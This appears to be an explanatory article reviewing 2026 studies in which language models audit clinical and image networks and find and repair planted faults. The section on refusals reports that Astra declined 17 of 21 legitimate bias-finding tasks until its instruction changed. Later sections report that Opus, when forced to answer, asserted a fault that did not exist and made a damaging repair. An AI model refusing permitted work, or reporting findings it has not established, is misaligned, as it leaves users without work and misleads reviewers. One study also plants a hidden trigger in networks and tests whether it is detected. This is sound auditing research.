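A language model may not need a summary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi and collaborators reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights that the network had been trained to play the video game Pong. Weights are the numbers a network learns during training, and people can understand little by reading them directly.

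Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether Astra could audit clinical prediction networks this way. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, gave each one ten clinical inputs and ten invented laboratory values, and trained networks to predict death within a month. They planted a relationship in some of the data. In one version, the log odds of death rose by 0.9 for each unit of a laboratory value above 6, so a value of 10 multiplied the odds by about 37. In the other, risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Medical knowledge could not help Astra find these relationships, because the invented values had no medical meaning.

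Astra had to write a surrogate, a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. A run counted as a success if the formula contained the planted relationship with the right sign and at least half the strength it had in the network. The table shows the successes by network size, with the planted relationship at full strength. The calculator was a tool that ran code for Astra.

| Weights in the network | Threshold, no tools | Two high values, no tools | Both kinds, with calculator |
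|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 2,817 | not tested | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 12 of 12 |
| 11,009 | not tested | not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | not tested | 12 of 12 |

Without tools, reading became unreliable once the network had 3,457 weights. In the failed runs, Astra correctly worked out how the network behaved near one typical patient, but then applied the result to all patients.

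With the calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in any of the 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. In 18 of these 60 runs, the calculator gave Astra the network's predictions but not its weights, and the results were just as good.

The same held for a more realistic fault. One network was trained on records that understated the death rate among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families take dying patients home and nobody records the deaths. With the calculator, Astra identified this group in 6 of 6 runs, three with the weights and three without. On a network trained on unbiased records, Astra raised one false alarm in six runs.

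Astra benefited from being able to calculate, not from seeing the weights. Its method is closer to the trial and error of the workers in Beat the Machine than to reading a list of rules, though Astra can try thousands of inputs in a few minutes. The method also works on a commercial model whose owner reveals only its predictions. With this approach, the auditor tests the model first and then writes the summary for a person to read.

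### Refusals and the choice of a reference

Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that asked it to find or repair a distorted group when it had no tools and only the default instruction "Answer the user's request". It argued that nobody can call a group's predicted risk distorted without saying what the risk should be. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible option wherever the request left something unspecified, and to state its choice. It declined none of the next 24 tasks.

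The refusals therefore depended on the instruction, but the objection was mathematically sound. In the runs with the calculator, Astra chose its own reference, an additive model fitted to an invented population. It counted a group as a departure if the group's risk differed from that model's prediction. Another reference could produce a different list of departures, so a reviewer needs to know which one the auditor used.

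### Scripts that know what to look for

A short program with access only to predictions also found the women farmers. It tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no inputs, with an optional age limit, in under a second. It set the age limit at 70 instead of 65, so its group covered only 53% of the affected women. Two of the three other OpenAI models that Liu and Yang tried with the calculator made the same mistake, and the third missed the group. Astra got the limit almost exactly right. It also had to design its own search, whereas Liu and Yang knew what kind of group they had planted when they wrote the program.

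*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), a concurrent study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also found that simple programs did well. Nusrat and Nusrat trained small networks to screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. A network had to send a request to a physicist if the request met any of four written conditions, such as a dose goal that the patient's anatomy made impossible, and to automated planning otherwise. Opus received the four rules and the network's weights, but no data or tools.

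The researchers hid a rule in 12 networks by making it apply in the training data only when another rule also applied, so each network could ignore the hidden rule without making a training error. They shifted a dose threshold in three more networks and planted a trigger in another three. The trigger was a narrow range of tumour volumes for which the network overlooked a missing structure. Opus named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, missing two of the three triggers. It repaired all 16, changing a median of three numbers per network.

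Simple statistics identified the same 15 hidden rules and shifted thresholds. For example, a network that ignores a rule tends to have small weights on that rule's inputs, which software can check immediately. Testing detected flaws even better. Running all the networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing their answers with the written rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. This worked because the correct answer to every request was known, which is rarely true for a model that predicts death or recognises pets.

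The best evidence on unanticipated mistakes comes from four pilot networks with a fault that Nusrat and Nusrat had not planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. In all four, Opus found the planted fault but missed the accidental one, even though one of the rules it was shown covered missing structures.

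### Long lists from models of real patients

Both studies used small networks and simulated data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models trained on data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left 8 others clean. Some flaws lowered the predicted log odds of a bad outcome by 1 for a subgroup, so a patient with a 50% risk got a prediction of 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden step. Astra could only query the models, and it audited each one three times.

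The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same classifier, in which the researchers had reversed the weakest of the chosen risk factors. A program written to detect these three kinds of flaw, and given a list of known risk factors, found all 24 flaws.

Astra's surrogates explained on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' log odds, and an analyst's surrogate explained 95.9%. But Astra's typically had 128 terms and the analyst's 42, so Astra's more faithful summaries were also much harder for a person to read.

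The lists of problems were long too. Of 1,089 reports that software could check against the models, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. For steps and subgroups, the test required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log odds. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller, or something that affected only some patients. The other 164 failed reports, 15% of all checkable reports, described things the software could not find in the models.

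Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per run for the clean models and 10.0 for the flawed ones, so a reviewer who only counted problems would have preferred the flawed models. The order of the list was more informative, as the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. However, 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those the software could not find the first problem listed in the model. A high position on the list is a good reason to check a problem early, but it isn't evidence that the problem exists.

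Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a medical reader would not expect. Of the 601 relationships from clean models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A description can therefore be faithful to the model even if few of the relationships in it hold in patients.

### Faults that nobody announced

The stroke prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it named the three kinds of problem to report, which is a substantial hint. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave fewer hints. They gave image models faults that can occur when someone moves a model to a new system, such as inverted colours in incoming pictures or some weights stored in the wrong order. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights and run the model on a limited number of images. In most rounds, its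 instructions said there might be no fault, one or several, and they never listed the possible kinds.

The strongest evidence that a language model can find a fault without being told what to look for comes from comparing the agent with a script that the researchers wrote after seeing earlier faults and repairs. On five kinds of fault that the agent had not met before, it repaired all 15 models, while the script repaired only 4. On kinds of fault that the researchers knew when they wrote the script, the agent repaired 33 of 48 models and the script repaired 30. The agent also left all 21 fault-free models unedited.

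But these faults differ from the ones a classifier learns from its data. Each broken model had once worked, and the agent could use traces of the model's normal behaviour, such as stored averages of its internal activity, to see what had changed. On a model without such a reference, the agent missed faults that lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. A pet classifier that has always used colour never classified white dogs correctly, so it has no correct behaviour to restore.

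### What the reviewer decides and checks

An auditor can report that a model gives women farmers a low risk, but can't tell from predictions alone whether these women survive more often or their deaths go unrecorded. Someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records might be able to tell. Whether a pattern is a mistake also depends on the model's intended use, as it did with the asthma pattern. In the radiotherapy study, written rules already defined what counted as a mistake.

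The reviewer also has to check that each reported fault exists, and software can do much of this by querying the model. Nusrat and Nusrat tested 49 claims from their audits and confirmed 37, found 8 partly right, and rejected 4. All four false claims attributed a fault to the same rule, the only one with two conditions. Opus had also named this rule as the most likely to fail when asked to guess without seeing any weights, so the false claims probably came from prior expectation where evidence was lacking.

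In other tests of weight reading, models also combined evidence from the weights with memory. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude named the video game a network had learned in 14 of 20 attempts, partly by matching large weights to what it remembered of how the games store information. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) covers image classifiers. According to Li and colleagues' summary of its results, Opus 5.5 did local arithmetic correctly but relied on familiar public datasets, and failed when one dataset's labels were reordered.

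A language model's conclusion that a network has no fault also needs checking. Opus reached that conclusion for only two of five fault-free radiotherapy networks before its time or output limit ran out. When the researchers then required an answer for another fault-free network, Opus reported a fault that did not exist, and its repair, which changed two numbers, made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

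Even a sound diagnosis can lead to a bad repair. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the log odds of one group by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else unchanged. The network could not do this, so Astra raised everyone's by 0.8, which made the largest error for any patient as small as possible but defeated the purpose of changing only one group. In the radiotherapy study, some repairs worked in testing but used numbers too large for the 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use for speed. In that format, most of these networks sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

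Programs scored the findings and repairs in these 2026 audits. None of the studies tested whether a doctor or physicist reading an auditor's report would accept the true findings, reject the false ones and approve only safe repairs.
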